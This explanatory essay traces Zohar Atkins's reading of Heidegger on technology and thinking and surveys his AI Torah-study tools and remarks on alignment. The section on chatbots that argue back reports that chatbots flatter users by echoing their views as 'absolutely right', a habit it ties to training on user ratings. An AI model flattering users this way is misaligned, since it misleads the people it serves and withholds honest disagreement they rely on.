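# Zohar Atkins on Heidegger, artificial intelligence and what thinking is

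## Heidegger on technology, calculation and thinking

Zohar Atkins is a rabbi, philosopher and poet. He has a doctorate in theology from Oxford and rabbinic ordination from the Jewish Theological Seminary, and in 2018 he published a book on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). His Substack newsletter, *What Is Called Thinking?*, is named after a course of Heidegger's lectures, and in late 2025 he wrote there about artificial intelligence. The question is whether AI systems, above all large language models, think or only calculate. Developers train these models to predict text, and the models can answer questions, write and reason in words. Heidegger drew the contrast between thinking and calculating in the 1950s, and he meant something unusual by both terms.

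### Technology as a way of revealing

Heidegger's lifelong subject was Being, his word for what it is for anything to be and to show itself as meaningful. He distinguished Being from any particular thing. A hammer is a thing, but the fact that it shows up as something to drive nails with, and not as a lump of iron on a stick, belongs to its Being. This interest led Heidegger to technology, because he wanted to know how things show up for people in an age of machines.

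In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts as correct the common view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity. This holds for a jet aircraft as well as for a weather vane. But he thinks a statement can be correct about a thing and still miss what the thing is, and that people misunderstand technology most when they regard it as neutral.

His own answer starts from causes, because a means is something that brings about an effect. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted four causes. For a silver chalice, they are the silver, the shape, the rite it will serve, and the silversmith. Modern readers tend to treat the smith as the real cause, because they take a cause to be whatever produces a result. Heidegger believes the Greeks saw the chalice as indebted to all four, which together let it come into view as a chalice. Making then brings something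 out of hiddenness, and Heidegger takes the Greek word for truth, *aletheia*, to mean unhiddenness. He concludes that technology is a way of revealing, in which things show themselves as one sort of thing rather than another.

Much of this depends on the reading of Greek words, and a reader who doubts that etymology can settle what technology is will find a better reason to believe the conclusion in Heidegger's examples. An old windmill turns only when the wind blows, and the miller stores none of the wind. In a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, by contrast, the river's pressure drives turbines, the turbines drive generators, and a network sends the current wherever someone wants it. A wooden bridge had joined the banks for centuries and left the river as it was. Heidegger argues that the plant reverses this order, so that the river now belongs to the power station and is a supplier of water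 power because that is what the station needs. He contrasts this Rhine with the one in a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin. To the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he answers that it is now one only as a sight that the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups.

Things treated this way become what he calls *Bestand*, or standing-reserve, meaning stock kept ready for use. An airliner on a runway is an object, but as standing-reserve it is a guarantee of transport, with every part ready for take-off. Administrators describe people the same way when they talk of human resources or a clinic's supply of patients. Heidegger's forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now directs his work because paper-makers need cellulose and publishers need paper. The newspapers printed on that paper then give readers ready-made opinions.

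Heidegger calls the essence of modern technology *Gestell*, an ordinary German word for a rack or frame, which translators render as "enframing." It means a way of seeing in which everything appears as something to be ordered and used. No machine is an instance of enframing, and nobody invented it. Heidegger holds that it came before power machinery, since seventeenth-century physicists already approached nature as a set of forces they could calculate in advance. He expects that physicists will never give up the demand that nature remain "orderable as a system of information."

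The contrast between modern technology and older techniques is less sharp than Heidegger's examples suggest. Long before power stations, millers dammed streams and kept ponds so that they would have water when they needed it. Heidegger's argument still holds if the difference lies in how much people treat as a resource. A medieval millstream could also be a fishery and a parish boundary, and the miller did not see the whole valley as a reserve of power.

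That loss of other ways of seeing is what Heidegger means by the danger. He grants that machines can kill, but he locates the threat elsewhere. People for whom everything is standing-reserve stop seeing things otherwise, and they also stop noticing that theirs is one way of seeing at all. Such people feel like lords of the earth while they come to the brink of counting as stock themselves. (Only to the brink: because human beings take part in the ordering, he says, they never turn into mere stock.)

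Heidegger builds on Hölderlin's line that where danger is, a saving power also grows. He argues that enframing is still a way of revealing, and revealing requires someone to whom things appear. Anyone who notices this has noticed something about human beings that does not fit the description of a resource. Heidegger denies that human action can counter the danger directly, because trying to control technology means treating it as an instrument again. He looks instead to reflection and, with less confidence, to art, which the Greeks called *techne*, the same word they used for craft. This gives engineers and lawmakers no instructions, and Heidegger would have said that their wish for instructions is part of the problem, which makes his position hard to refute as well as hard to use.

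### Calculative and meditative thinking

Heidegger put this more concretely to a general audience on October 30, 1955, in a memorial address in his home town of Messkirch for the composer Conradin Kreutzer, a native of the district. He told the townspeople that people of the time, himself included, were in flight from thinking. He anticipated the objection that nobody had ever planned and researched so much, and he agreed with it. He said this planning and research was indispensable, but was only one kind of thinking.

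Heidegger used the term "calculative thinking" for the thinking people do when they plan, organize or investigate. They start from given conditions, reckon with them for some purpose, and count on a definite result. He said explicitly that such thinking remains calculation even when it uses neither numbers nor a computer. A general choosing where to cross a river is calculating in this sense, and so is a host working out who should sit beside whom. It follows, though Heidegger did not say so, that the arithmetic inside a language model is not enough to show that the model only calculates in his sense, and that a great deal of skilled human work, perhaps most of it, is calculative.

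Meditative thinking dwells on the meaning of what is, with no result fixed in advance. Heidegger told his listeners that anyone can do it, not only philosophers, by staying with what lies closest, though it takes practice and the patience of a farmer waiting to see whether the seed comes up. A dialogue that he wrote in 1944–45 and later published together with the address clarifies what it means to fix no result in advance. One of the speakers distinguishes awaiting something, which involves already picturing it, from waiting, which leaves open what the waiting is for.

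In the address, Heidegger cited the American chemist Wendell Stanley, who had told a meeting of Nobel laureates that summer that chemists would soon be able to synthesize and alter living substance at will. Heidegger did not dispute the forecast. He complained that people notice such a statement, and even admire its daring, but never ask what it would mean for it to come true. He feared that people might some day accept calculative thinking as the only kind, and he called this a far greater danger than a third world war, one that threatens precisely when the danger of war has passed. This ranking is hard to accept, because people killed in a war can no longer meditate either. Heidegger was speaking about atomic energy, and *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, by the philosopher Iain Thomson (2025), extends his analysis to newer technologies.

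Heidegger thought it foolish to attack technology blindly. He recommended an attitude he called *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, a word the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart had used for letting go of the world. A person with this attitude uses technical devices without letting them dominate, and can put them down at any time. This advice is easier to apply to a radio than to an electricity grid or software that an employer requires, since nobody can give those up alone. Heidegger would answer that releasement concerns a person's inner relation to devices, not the ability to switch them off. He linked it with what he called openness to the mystery, a readiness to admit that the meaning of the technical age remains hidden from the people living in it.

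In the address, Heidegger also tied meditative thinking to rootedness in native soil and asked whether good work could flourish without a homeland. This part is less attractive, but his distinction between the two kinds of thinking does not depend on it.

### What calls on us to think

In the address, Heidegger tells his listeners that they should meditate but says little about how people come to do so. He had worked on that question a few years earlier, in the lectures he gave at the University of Freiburg in 1951 and 1952, whose title Atkins borrowed. Heidegger had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and served as the university's rector, and after the war the authorities barred him from teaching. According to The Great Thinkers' *What Is Called Thinking?*, an online guide to the book, these were his first permitted lectures there since 1944 and his last before formal retirement.

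The German title, *Was heisst Denken?*, contains a pun that English only half preserves. The verb *heissen* can mean "to be called" or "to mean," and in older usage it can also mean "to bid someone do something." Heidegger finds four questions in the title:

1. What does the word "thinking" mean?
2. How has the philosophical tradition, under the name of logic, defined thinking?
3. What do we need in order to think well?
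4. What calls on us to think?

In *What Is Called Thinking?*, Heidegger insists that the decisive question is what calls on us to think, and that the other questions make sense only in light of it. He uses "call" in a gentle sense, closer to commending or entrusting than to giving orders, as when we call a guest in.

Heidegger says thinking needs a call because the capacity to think, which people plainly have, doesn't guarantee that they will. In his view, we can do only what we incline toward, and we truly incline only toward something that inclines toward us. Anyone who has tried to have an idea by deciding to have one will recognize part of what he means. The call comes from whatever gives us food for thought of itself and at all times, not just when a problem comes up. Since Heidegger identifies thinking with a relation to Being, the call ultimately comes from Being.

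This makes "what is thinking?" a different kind of question. A researcher who studies thinking as a process can leave out who is doing it, because the laws of logic hold no matter who applies them. But for Heidegger, anyone who asks what calls on us to think is asking about themselves, so the thinker can't be left out. He compares thinking to swimming, which people learn by getting into the river rather than by reading a treatise.

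The best-known claim of the lectures is that we are still not thinking, and that nothing else about the present age gives us more to think about. Heidegger spends several hours explaining that this is not the scolding it sounds like. He includes himself, "me first of all," and by "still not" he means that people are already on the way to thinking. He explains the failure mainly by the withdrawal of what most needs thought, rather than by laziness. In his view, it has always withdrawn from human beings and draws them after it by withdrawing. This last claim is obscure, and he admits to his students that it looks like a hollow assertion and has nothing to do with scientific knowledge.

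"Science does not think" belongs to the same argument. Heidegger calls this inability the good fortune of science, because it lets scientists get on with their work, and he adds that the sciences know infinitely more than thinking does. His point is that a science cannot use its own methods to find out what that science is. A historian can explore a period from every side without learning through historical research what history is, and a mathematician cannot establish with a formula what mathematics is. Logicians have proved theorems about the limits of proof, and we learn a great deal about formal systems from them. But whether they show what mathematics is remains a philosophical dispute, which is roughly enough to support Heidegger's point.

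Heidegger compares thinking to a handicraft rather than to research, and takes a cabinetmaker's apprentice as his example. The apprentice has to learn to use the tools and know the usual forms of furniture, but becomes a cabinetmaker only by responding to the different kinds of wood and the shapes that wood might take. Without that responsiveness, Heidegger says, the craft is busywork that will be directed by business concerns. Similarly, he says that people in everyday talk use words like buckets, as containers for a meaning that is already there, while thinkers and poets have to dig for the meaning again each time, as one digs for a spring.

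Heidegger uses etymology to connect thinking with memory and thanks. The English words "think" and "thank" are related, as *denken* and *danken* are in German, and he traces both to an old word for a gathering of the mind that recalls what matters to it. Memory in this sense is a steady devotion to something past, present or still to come, which is more than just retaining past facts. Thinking is also a way of giving thanks, on his account, because people receive both the ability to think and something to think about as a gift, and the fitting response is to think.

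The words for thinking and thanking are related, but it does not follow that thinking is a form of thanks. Heidegger himself raises the objection that one word in one language cannot reveal the nature of something common to all mankind. He replies that logic has the same problem, since it comes from *logos*, a single Greek word. This is a fair point against anyone who takes logic as the self-evident measure of thought, but it casts doubt on both accounts rather than supporting his.

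### Cybernetics in philosophy's place

Heidegger also worried about logic because he thought it was replacing philosophy. He told his Freiburg students that mathematical logic was about to take over the field, especially in America, because its results served the construction of a technological universe. In 1966 he told two journalists from *Der Spiegel* that philosophy was dissolving into the separate sciences. When they asked what was taking its place, he gave the successor a broader name, "cybernetics."

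Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Heidegger probably chose it because cyberneticians described a thermostat, a nerve and an office in the same vocabulary of signals and feedback, and so demanded of living things and institutions what he had said physicists demand of nature. The philosopher Howard Caygill thinks that by the time of the interview Heidegger had settled on the view that cybernetics succeeds philosophy. Heidegger also said in the interview that a photograph of the Earth from space had shocked him, and Caygill asks whether it unsettled his thinking or merely confirmed and illustrated it.

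The remark is more directly relevant to AI than the power station is, because some of the earliest work on artificial neural networks, the predecessors of today's language models, came out of cybernetics. But it was a short answer to a question about the fate of an academic discipline. Heidegger did not describe a machine that converses or argue that such a machine could not think.

Caygill describes the first part of the interview as a long and cautious account of Heidegger's actions under National Socialism. It also touches on his notorious sentence about the "inner truth and greatness" of that movement, which he explained as the encounter between planetary technology and modern man. Heidegger thus also used his theory of technology to explain his own politics.

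*Der Spiegel* published its interview with Heidegger in 1976, a few days after his death. The headline was his statement that only a god could still save us. He had told the journalists that philosophy could not directly change the state of the world, and that thinking and poetry could at most prepare people for the god's arrival or absence.

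## What Atkins keeps and changes in Heidegger

Atkins accepts most of Heidegger's account of what is wrong with the modern age, but he finds Heidegger too reluctant to say what anyone should do about it. He worked out his response in a doctoral thesis and then in the 2018 book of the same title. Both predate today's language models, so they are evidence of how Atkins reads Heidegger but not of what he thinks about AI.

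### Three modern problems

In *Unframing existence*, Atkins (2014) argues that modernity itself, and not just individual weakness, makes it hard to be an ethical and religious person, though he does not think this excuses anyone from trying. He traces the difficulty to an instrumental conception of truth and a denial of finitude, meaning the limits of a human life, above all its mortality. His 2018 book, *An Ethical and Theological Appropriation of Heidegger's Critique of Modernity*, adds a third problem, that modern culture teaches people to see the human being as "the most important raw material," a phrase he takes from Heidegger.

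People have an instrumental conception of truth when they value truths only for what they can do with them. It's fine to want a map to be accurate so that you can get home. But if you ask how a friend is doing only to judge whether it's a good time to ask for a loan, you may get a true answer and still miss what the friend was telling you.

The claim about finitude is more controversial. Atkins holds that nothing could be meaningful without mortality, and that modern people are wrong to regard mortality as simply bad. The usual argument is that an afternoon with a child matters partly because the parent has a limited number of afternoons. This shows at most that some limit is necessary, not that eighty years is better than eight hundred. The objection doesn't refute Atkins's claim as he words it, because he denies only that finitude is "a categorically bad thing." A death can be terrible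 for the person who dies even if a life that never ended would lack something.

Atkins says the three problems are related, and it is easy to see how. If truths matter only for their usefulness, then people also matter only for their usefulness, and their mortality looks like a defect.

Atkins calls this diagnosis of Heidegger's good, but he calls the prescriptions "mostly opaque and digressive." He gives two reasons for Heidegger's reticence. Heidegger thought the demand for measurable solutions was itself a symptom, which people could address only after a much deeper change in outlook. He also thought theory alone could not bring about that change, because people have to live it. Atkins takes both points seriously but thinks they leave room for advice. His own is to practice listening and gratitude.

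Atkins offers listening and giving thanks as answers to all three problems. People who listen or give thanks relate to truth without trying to use it. They also come to see their limits as something positive, since they would have nothing to listen for if they already had everything. And they are neither masters of what they hear nor mere objects. The "unframing" in the title, a response to Heidegger's "enframing," presumably means letting people and things appear in this way, as something other than resources.

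Gratitude can become a technique too, as it does for people who keep gratitude journals to sleep better. Atkins seems aware of this risk. David Bashevkin, who hosts the Jewish ideas podcast 18Forty, asked him whether anyone can still argue for the "value add" of Jewish life. Atkins thought there was room for the argument but did not want to lead with it, because talking that way already treats religion as part of the wellness industry. He said the value of Judaism is that it is true "in the deep sense."

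### Ontology as something everyone does

The book is organized around the claim that ontology is an existential project and not simply a philosophical one. In the narrow sense, ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what "Being" means. Atkins takes a wider sense from *Being and Time* (1927), where Heidegger said that ontology is possible only as phenomenology, by which he meant letting what shows itself be seen just as it shows itself. But nobody does this from a neutral position, because people always interpret, and they have a stake in the interpretation because they are concerned about their own being. (Heidegger's word for this kind of being is *Dasein*, literally "being there.") Whenever people interpret a situation, they bring one aspect into focus and cover up others. Atkins concludes that everyone does ontology all the time, including people who have never heard the word.

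A nurse entering a hospital room might see a frightened patient or a bed that the ward needs by noon. Both descriptions are correct. Which one stands out to the nurse is an ontological matter in Atkins's sense, and it will affect what the nurse does next.

Atkins uses "care," Heidegger's term for the basic structure of human existence, both to describe something people cannot help doing and to demand something they never fully achieve. These two uses need to be connected, because the fact that everyone already cares about Being in some way does not show that anyone ought to care about it better. I think this is a better objection than saying that Atkins has just found a grander name for attention.

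Atkins is also unusually relaxed about Heidegger's vocabulary. He treats "Being" as "a liturgical term," a placeholder for what can never be put into words correctly, and sees little point in trying to define it. Heidegger grew dissatisfied with the word too and tried other spellings. Atkins thinks readers go wrong if they master the jargon and can then talk only to others who know it. He thinks they also go wrong if they translate it all into concepts that analytic philosophers would accept, because they lose the poetry. He keeps the early terms but drops Heidegger's rules for using them. Charles Conway, who reviewed the book for Reading Religion in 2020, reports that "Being" in Atkins's account stands for meaningfulness, which finite people experience only in part and in isolated moments. This is much easier to work with than most explanations of Being. Conway also notes that the introduction,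 which explains Heidegger's ideas, takes up 64 of the book's 235 pages.

### An ethics from a philosopher who wrote none

Heidegger never wrote an ethics. In his "Letter on Humanism" (1947), he recalls that soon after *Being and Time* appeared, a young friend asked him when he would write one. He answers by going back to the Greek word *ethos*, which he translates as "abode." He suggests that thinking about how human beings dwell in relation to Being is already the original ethics.

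Atkins takes this as an invitation to do ethics without metaphysics, though many readers have found it evasive. Heidegger uses "metaphysics" to mean, roughly, the habit of deciding in advance what things are, using general concepts that a detached observer applies to objects. An ethics without it would start from a willingness to let other people, and one's own way of life, raise questions that one has not already answered, rather than from a definition of human nature used to derive rules.

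Others had gone some way in this direction. Nelson (2008), in *Heidegger and the Questionability of the Ethical*, finds in Heidegger's language an ethics of encounter distinct from both rules and lists of virtues. Davies (2017), in *Heidegger's Conversations*, looks to Heidegger's dialogues for an ethics of conversation centered on poetic language. Atkins's treatment of being needed, to which he devotes a chapter, is more distinctive.

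The later Heidegger held that Being needs human beings, because nothing can show itself as meaningful without someone to show itself to. *Heidegger's Legacy and the Need/Use of Being*, an article on this idea, considers the objection that things older than our species existed without us. If Being means meaningfulness, as in Conway's account of Atkins, the reply is that a trilobite could exist without anyone, but it could not be evidence of an ancient sea until someone was there to take it as evidence.

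Atkins adds that people are also needed by one another. According to Reading Religion, he argues that we find ourselves in a world with others and owe them the dignity of being persons, and that this can lead to mutual love and help. This makes other people much more central than they usually are in Heidegger's work.

It also bears on the best-known ethical criticism of Heidegger, by the French Jewish philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who had studied with him in Freiburg. Levinas objected that Heidegger put ontology before ethics, so that the other person became one more thing to understand. According to a review of *Between Levinas and Heidegger* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Levinas used "ethics" to mean an obligation without which nothing would have meaning, rather than a moral code or a theory of virtue. Atkins cites an example from Levinas's Talmudic readings, a rabbinic story in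 which God warns the newly created world that it will return to chaos unless Israel accepts the Torah. Levinas concludes that the world exists so that the ethical order can be fulfilled.

Atkins replies that neither ontology nor ethics comes first. They are distinct, but in life each presupposes the other. The nurse has to see a frightened person before feeling any obligation to that person, but only someone already moved by other people's needs is likely to see the fear. I find this persuasive as a description but less effective against Levinas's main claim. He could agree that the two are always mixed in practice and still insist that the obligation gives the seeing its point.

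Elliot Wolfson, a scholar of Jewish mysticism, reads Atkins in a way that would narrow the gap. In an endorsement for Atkins's book, he says that for Atkins, the human task of letting the truth of Being appear is "a covenantal phenomenology." A covenant binds both parties, so if Wolfson is right, letting things show themselves fulfills an obligation.

### A theology from a philosopher who kept God out

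Heidegger grew up Catholic and was meant for the priesthood. According to *Heidegger and Theology*, his work in philosophy led him first to Protestantism and then to an atheistic method, though theological themes and sources never left his writing. In *Heidegger's Atheism*, Hemming explains this method as a limit on what philosophy may claim. Philosophers can help people understand their own existence, but they cannot settle which God, if any, people might encounter.

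Atkins crosses this line on purpose. He calls the book a work of constructive theology, meaning that he is building a religious position rather than reporting someone else's, and he says in its opening lines that he is not trying to say anything Heidegger would agree with. He still thinks Heidegger is useful here, because if the trouble with modern religion is that believers treat God as an object to have correct opinions about, or as a means to a better life, then they can learn from Heidegger, who spent decades attacking that attitude toward everything else.

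Conway goes further and supposes that Heidegger would have applauded. He points to a lecture of the 1920s, but in it Heidegger only allowed theologians to draw on ontology if they chose to. Heidegger later said in the "Letter on Humanism" that Being is not God, and he told an audience in Zurich in 1951 that if he ever wrote a theology, the word "Being" would not appear in it. Conway's summary of the book repeatedly puts "God" in parentheses after "Being." If Atkins simply equated the two, he would be doing what Heidegger warned against, but his description of "Being" as a liturgical placeholder suggests something looser, a word that helps people turn toward God without claiming to say what God is.

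The idea that Being needs human beings also has a counterpart in a Jewish dispute, which Atkins describes in a note. The medieval philosopher Maimonides held that God, strictly speaking, feels and wants nothing. Abraham Joshua Heschel, a twentieth-century rabbi and theologian, insisted that God needs man. Although his view resembles Heidegger's on this point, Heschel presented biblical theology as an alternative to Heidegger's philosophy. *God, Being, Pathos*, an essay on that critique, concludes that Heschel misread Heidegger. If that is right, Atkins's project looks more promising.

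George Pattison, a theologian at Glasgow, called Atkins's book "a work of thinking and a work of prayer." He is not neutral, since the library record of the thesis also lists him, presumably as its supervisor. Conway, who had no such connection, also praised the book's clarity and footnotes, recommended it for graduate seminars, and disputed none of its main claims. He also said that it yields the outline of an ethical "system," a compliment that fits poorly with the book's warning against fixed concepts.

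### Heidegger's Nazism

Heidegger joined the Nazi party ten days after he became rector at Freiburg, according to Logos Journal's review of *Heidegger in Ruins*, a book by the historian Richard Wolin. Anyone who draws an ethics from Heidegger has to explain why his party membership doesn't rule this out, perhaps especially a rabbi like Atkins.

The German philosopher Theodor Adorno called Heidegger's thought fascist to its innermost core. Such hostility predated the Nazi regime. Walter Benjamin and Bertolt Brecht were planning to "demolish" Heidegger around 1930, according to a review in Phenomenological Reviews of Adorno's lectures on ontology. Adorno's own attack culminated in *The Jargon of Authenticity* (1964), in which he argued that solemn words like "authenticity" made talk with little content sound deep.

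In his chapter on thinking, Atkins collects evidence that the two men were closer than this suggests. He cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that Adorno came to a view very similar to Heidegger's on the limits of objectifying thought. He also cites a letter in which Adorno conceded that Heidegger was in a way "not all that different from us." Both placed some hope in art. Their closeness is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only fascists share Heidegger's philosophical concerns, since Adorno was a Marxist of Jewish descent whom the Nazis drove into exile. It doesn't answer the charge about jargon, which Atkins partly concedes when he complains of Heidegger's "cult-like language."

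According to Reading Religion, Atkins separates Heidegger's ontology from his politics. The ontology calls for an open, questioning attitude toward what is meaningful, but it doesn't prescribe rules of conduct. It therefore did not prescribe Nazism, and Atkins can use it without excusing Heidegger. Sikka (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that Heidegger's insights into cultural identity still hold despite his support for the regime.

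If this separation leaves the ontology so open that it is compatible with joining the Nazi party, it is hard to see how much ethical guidance the ontology can give. Atkins could say that Heidegger failed to live up to his own thinking, since a party line leaves little open to question. I think that is the better defense, but it requires the ontology to rule some things out, so the ontology would no longer be neutral about conduct.

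A more specific problem is that Heidegger's private *Black Notebooks*, which began to appear in 2014, the year of Atkins's thesis, contain antisemitic passages that are part of his philosophy. According to another review in Phenomenological Reviews, Heidegger says in them that Judaism contributed to the forgetting of Being, and may even have caused it, because Jews supposedly do nothing but calculate and swindle. The reviewer concludes that readers can no longer separate the man from his thought, as they commonly did.

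Heidegger used calculation as a slur against Jews, which matters a great deal for his contrast between calculating and thinking. The contrast does not depend on the slur, because his 1955 definition of calculative thinking concerns how people think, not who they are. But anyone who adopts the contrast should be suspicious when it is used to sort people into those who think and those who merely calculate.

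### Thinking as a practice

For Atkins, thinking begins with listening. In the chapter on thinking, he describes an attitude that is neither domineering nor passive, and asks how it might help people meet another person, or God. He compares this attitude with the beginner's mind of Zen and with a saying in the Mishnah, the early rabbinic collection, that the wise are those who learn from everyone. He also retells a medieval Islamic parable about a poet whose teacher tells him to memorize 100,000 lines of verse. When the poet returns ten years later, having memorized them, the teacher tells him to forget them all. Unlike the memorizing, the forgetting can't be tested objectively. A master needs technique but does not let it crowd out freshness.

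The same idea of thinking is behind the name of Atkins's Substack. In *What is What Is Called Thinking?*, its introductory page, he says the newsletter's name comes from Heidegger's "oracular" line that we are still not thinking. He asks what it means to think, says he can't answer directly, and hopes instead to demonstrate thinking as a practice "akin to prayer or running." He calls the newsletter a philosophical diary. A conversation he recorded for the Athenaeum Review podcast has the same title as the newsletter, and the episode's notes describe Etz Hasadeh, the organization he founded, as a center for "Existential Torah."

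Heidegger compared thinking with swimming, so running is a small change, but prayer is a bigger one because people usually pray to someone, in inherited words and often in company. Atkins explained why this matters to him on 18Forty, where he criticized philosophers who believe that having the right thoughts is all that counts, and said that philosophy was originally meant to be a way of life. He doesn't find that in universities, where specialization has convinced professors and everyone else that only professors can be philosophers. He contrasted this with the Torah, whose covenant includes the people who chop wood and carry water.

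Heidegger too had told the people of Messkirch that anyone can meditate, but he connected meditation with native soil. Atkins connects it with a tradition, which people can take with them when they move. He admits that a tradition can also become a burden, as he thinks Judaism was for Kafka. He doesn't try to merge his two inheritances. In the same interview he used the story of Jacob, who puts on his brother Esau's clothes to receive their father's blessing. He took Esau to stand for Rome, Christianity or philosophy, and he hopes that he has Esau's hands and that Jacob's voice comes through.

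## What Atkins says about AI, and what Atkins builds with it

Atkins's public record on AI consists of a few newsletter posts from 2025, some remarks to Jewish news outlets in 2026, and two pieces of software. He says much more about what AI can do for readers than about what AI is. In his 2026 interviews he doesn't say whether a language model thinks, mention Heidegger, or contrast meditative thinking with computation. Anyone who attributes a Heideggerian judgment of AI to him is therefore inferring it, mostly from a book he published four years before ChatGPT.

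### The posts of 2025

In the newsletter he named after Heidegger's lectures, Atkins announced "Aristotle in Your Pocket," subtitled "A New Way to Read the Classics," on July 29, 2025. On November 25 he published "A Vector Database 2,000 years in the making," subtitled "What if Oral Torah were written for LLMs?" A week later he published "What's Your Theology of AI?", which he presented as a challenge to Jewish educators. None of these titles or subtitles mentions Heidegger or contains a claim about whether machines think.

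Oral Torah is the rabbinic tradition of interpretation and debate that accompanies the written Hebrew Bible. LLM is short for large language model. A vector database stores each passage of text as a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software turns it into numbers too and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. A language model can use those passages to write an answer.

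The Talmud is partly like this. Its rabbis often jump from one topic to another because a phrase or principle recurs, and printers surround the text with commentaries and cross-references. But the rabbis also pair passages because the passages seem to contradict each other, and a search for similar passages won't show that they conflict. This is only one way to spell out the comparison, and not necessarily Atkins's.

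The newsletter's archive lists an earlier piece, "The Signature and the Shadow: From the Turing Test to the Picasso Test," dated May 20, 2025, as published on Second Voice, and gives no author. The title refers to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Second Voice also appears beside Atkins as co-author of a July essay on Ecclesiastes, so it is a collaborator or a sister publication of some kind. That is too little evidence to call the Picasso test Atkins's proposal or his criterion for whether machines think.

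### A library and a study partner

Atkins founded Lightning Studios, an AI education platform, in 2022. Its first AI-backed study project, the Great Library of Alexandria, opened in 2025 and is probably what "Aristotle in Your Pocket" announced. The library offers over 4,000 classic texts and an AI companion named Virgil. On the newsletter's introductory page, Atkins describes Virgil as "a Socratic AI guide" that people can talk to in the margins of the books. He recommends it a few lines below Heidegger's sentence that we are still not thinking, and doesn't comment on how the two relate.

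In June 2026 Atkins launched Yochai, an AI *chavruta*, the Hebrew word for a study partner. According to the journalist Judah Ari Gross (2026), in *With new venture Yochai, Rabbi Zohar Atkins hopes AI can make studying Torah 'delightful'*, it draws on over 1,000 bilingual texts, mostly from Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts. Users can ask questions about the texts as they read. Yochai also prepares study sheets and answers questions about Jewish law, such as whether people need to wear socks to synagogue. Users can add its WhatsApp number to a group chat. It won't write a *d'var Torah*, a short talk on the Torah, but asks the user questions that lead toward one. Atkins told Gross that it is "more like a co-pilot than a pure outsourcing device."

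Atkins's case for Yochai starts from the claim that learning is one of the great drivers of human flourishing. He argues that AI can adapt learning to each person, for instance by steering one reader toward the structure of a text and another toward its spirituality. This opens Torah study to people who would otherwise find it too hard to start. Since we are "social creatures," he expects them to share what they learn, leading to more teaching and learning. He therefore calls Yochai "the beginning of study, not the end," and doubts that anyone will give up classes or friends for it. The CJN, a Canadian Jewish news organization, reports a bolder version of his view, that AI bots will bring a renaissance in Jewish learning.

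The argument is weakest where it moves from people being social to people studying together. People who bought gramophones were social too, and many of them probably sang together less. Over 10,000 people from 38 countries had visited Yochai by September 2026, but we can't tell from that count whether they then joined a class or stopped going to one.

The appeal to flourishing is also a change of emphasis, since Atkins had been reluctant on 18Forty to lead with the "value add" of Jewish life. He may have been adapting to Gross's readers, as Gross writes for a news outlet that covers Jewish philanthropy. He also told Gross that he isn't trying to persuade anyone to study, only to make it easier for people who already want to.

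### A chatbot that argues back

In Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (June 2026), Atkins also said how he would like chatbots in general to behave. Discussing alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do good things and avoid bad ones, he pointed out that developers first have to define the good and decide how to handle dilemmas. Anthropic, for example, has published a 30,000-word "constitution" describing the values it wants its chatbot Claude to have, and in spring 2026 it invited religious leaders to two meetings. Atkins asked whether there could be a "Torah values AI," with Jewish virtues like debate and humility built in.

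It bothers Atkins that chatbots flatter their users. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Atkins imagines that many users are happy to hear that they are "absolutely right." He suggested that "some Talmudic AI" could offer a counterargument or several perspectives from the start, to remedy what he called "default solipsism." Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists, and the term fits because a chatbot that agrees with everything only restates the user's opinions in better prose.

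Atkins's wish for chatbots to disagree more is the closest to his book of all his remarks on AI. In the book, thinking begins with listening, and it is hard to listen to something that only repeats you. But Atkins didn't make this connection himself, and wanting chatbots to disagree more doesn't commit him to any view about whether they think.

The Talmud contains a story about the same problem. Rabbi Yohanan studied with Resh Lakish, a former bandit, who met each of his statements with twenty-four objections. After Resh Lakish died, the rabbis sent a learned replacement, who responded to every statement by citing a source that supported it. Rabbi Yohanan told him that he already knew he was right, and he missed the objections so badly that he lost his mind. (In September 2025 Atkins published a post about the friendship between a bandit and a scholar, presumably these two.)

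A chatbot that objects by default would still be a poor substitute for Resh Lakish, who objected because he saw a difficulty. If a program argues against everything, users can't judge their view by whether it objects. Someone who correctly believes that babies shouldn't eat honey does not need a second perspective. Atkins's proposal works only if the objections depend on the quality of the view, and a program that can do this is harder to build than one that always objects.

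The rabbis also settled some debates. In another Talmudic story, a heavenly voice declares that the rival schools of Hillel and Shammai both speak the words of the living God, but that the law follows Hillel. The rabbis say this is because Hillel's students were humble and taught their opponents' view before their own. A Talmudic AI would also need a way to get from debate to a decision, and Atkins has so far described only the part that raises objections.

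### The dispute over AI in Torah study

In spring 2026, eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means for Torah study* contrasted two essays. In one, Atkins argued that AI makes study more accessible. In the other, Rabbi Max Hollander explored the worry that bots give people answers and so spare them the "toil" of working through the texts.

Much depends on which barriers are meant. The Talmud is in Hebrew and Aramaic, without vowels or punctuation, and beginners can spend an evening finding out what a few lines say before they get to what the rabbis are arguing about. With a translation, they can read the lines but still have to work out the argument. Sefaria used Claude 3.7 to produce the first complete English translation of the *Kli Yakar*, an early-seventeenth-century Torah commentary, and one of its specialists, Rabbi Francis Nataf, checked the result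 line by line. This took six months instead of the eighteen a person would have needed. Few English readers will feel that the translation deprived them of worthwhile effort. That worry is more serious with a bot that also explains the argument, and Yochai's users decide for themselves how much to ask.

Some critics think even the first difficulty is valuable. In an essay for the magazine *Mosaic*, Adam Eilath, the head of a Jewish school, describes students on the Tunisian island of Djerba who memorize sacred texts by murmuring them over worn books. He contrasts them with students at an American school who read the Torah from a projected screen because finding their way around a printed Bible takes too long. He blames Sefaria above all. Jewish Journal's *The crisis in Jewish education is not about screens* concedes that much of what he describes is real but denies that screens are the underlying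 problem. If Eilath is right about Sefaria, his criticism also applies to Yochai, which gets most of its texts there.

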